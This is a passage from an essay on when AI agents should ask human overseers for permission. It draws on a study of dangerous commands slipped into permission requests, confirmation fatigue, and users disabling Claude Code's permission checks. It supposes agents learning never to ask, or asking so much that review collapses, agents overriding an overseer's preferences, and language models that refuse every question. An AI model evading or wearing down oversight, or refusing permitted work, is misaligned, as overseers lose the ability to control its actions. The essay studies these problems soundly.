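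More direct evidence comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default. But the software developer Simon Willison, writing independently, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real", and Anthropic has said that careful manual review may do better than its automated check.

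The off-switch formula implies that an agent gains less from asking a careless overseer. An invented example shows how this can mislead a designer. Out of 100 commands, 10 are risky and each has a 5% chance of causing harm. The other 90 are routine and each has a 0.1% chance. Preventing one harmful command is worth 300 reviews. The overseer catches 17% of harmful commands when requests are rare and 5% when the agent asks about everything.

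| Policy | Expected cost per 100 commands, in reviews |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 177 |
| Ask about everything | 268 |
| Ask about the risky commands | 162 |

Asking only about the risky commands is best. But if the designer has data only from an agent that asks about everything, they will assume that the overseer always catches 5%. They will then estimate the loss from asking about the risky commands at 180 and wrongly conclude that the agent should never ask. The loss assigned to a request should include the attention it takes away from later requests, much as it includes the delay when cases wait in a queue.

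An agent that asks about everything may also lead its overseer to stop reviewing altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These figures don't show how many users changed their settings because they got too many requests.

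### Advice without handing over the decision

So far we have treated the overseer's answer as final, but an agent can also ask for advice and then make the decision itself. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* studies systems that pay for an expert's numerical answer and correct it before using it. Suppose a forecaster's temperature predictions are two degrees too high on average. Their average squared error is 5, which falls to 1 once the system subtracts two degrees. The system's own predictions have an average squared error of 3, and the fee for asking is equivalent to an error of 1. Error and fee together come to 6 if the system uses the forecasts unchanged, which is worse than not asking, but only 2 if it corrects them, so it should ask every time.

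The system has to learn how to correct the experts' answers from the answers it pays for. Its early corrections are poor, so a useful expert can seem too expensive. If the system then stops asking, it has no new answers to learn from and may never find out that the expert was worth the fee. The method in the paper accounts for this by estimating how much of the early error could come from a correction the system hasn't finished learning, and it favors experts who might still prove useful. On four datasets, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

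In the experiments, the system saw the true outcome after every prediction, whether or not it had asked. That's realistic for weather and may be for some facts an agent needs from its overseer, but it's less realistic for the overseer's wishes. An agent that "corrects" its overseer's preferences can fail as Milli and colleagues' robot did when its model left out something the human cared about. An agent can therefore reasonably treat an overseer's statement about the weather as advice, but it shouldn't treat an order to stop that way.

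### Which results about classifiers apply to agents?

The cost rule applies to any single decision to ask, because it depends only on the costs and the chances of error. Overconfidence and weak signals have the same effects on agents as on classifiers. Both problems appeared in the experiments with language models, though the tasks were short.

Estimating the overseer's accuracy is harder. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but there may be no comparable test of an overseer's decision about what an agent should aim for. *Act or Escalate?* used the recorded human decision as the right answer, so the human could never be counted as wrong. An agent trained on such data would learn to defer whenever it is in doubt, as in the earlier case of the hospital with only one reading per scan.

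Training might make agents always ask or never ask, but this is still conjecture. If mistakes carry a heavy penalty and asking is always safe, an agent could learn to ask about everything and then get stuck as its gate saturates, like the language models that learned to refuse every question. However, those models were given short factual questions, and none of the experiments described here trained an agent on long tasks with a human overseer.

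An agent could also plausibly learn never to ask. If people approve 97% of requests, an agent trained on their responses would find that asking takes time and rarely changes anything. The cases where asking matters most may be rare in its training data. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and 1% of those are harmful, the agent would encounter only about 8 harmful, irreversible actions in 100,000, and a tired overseer might approve most of them.
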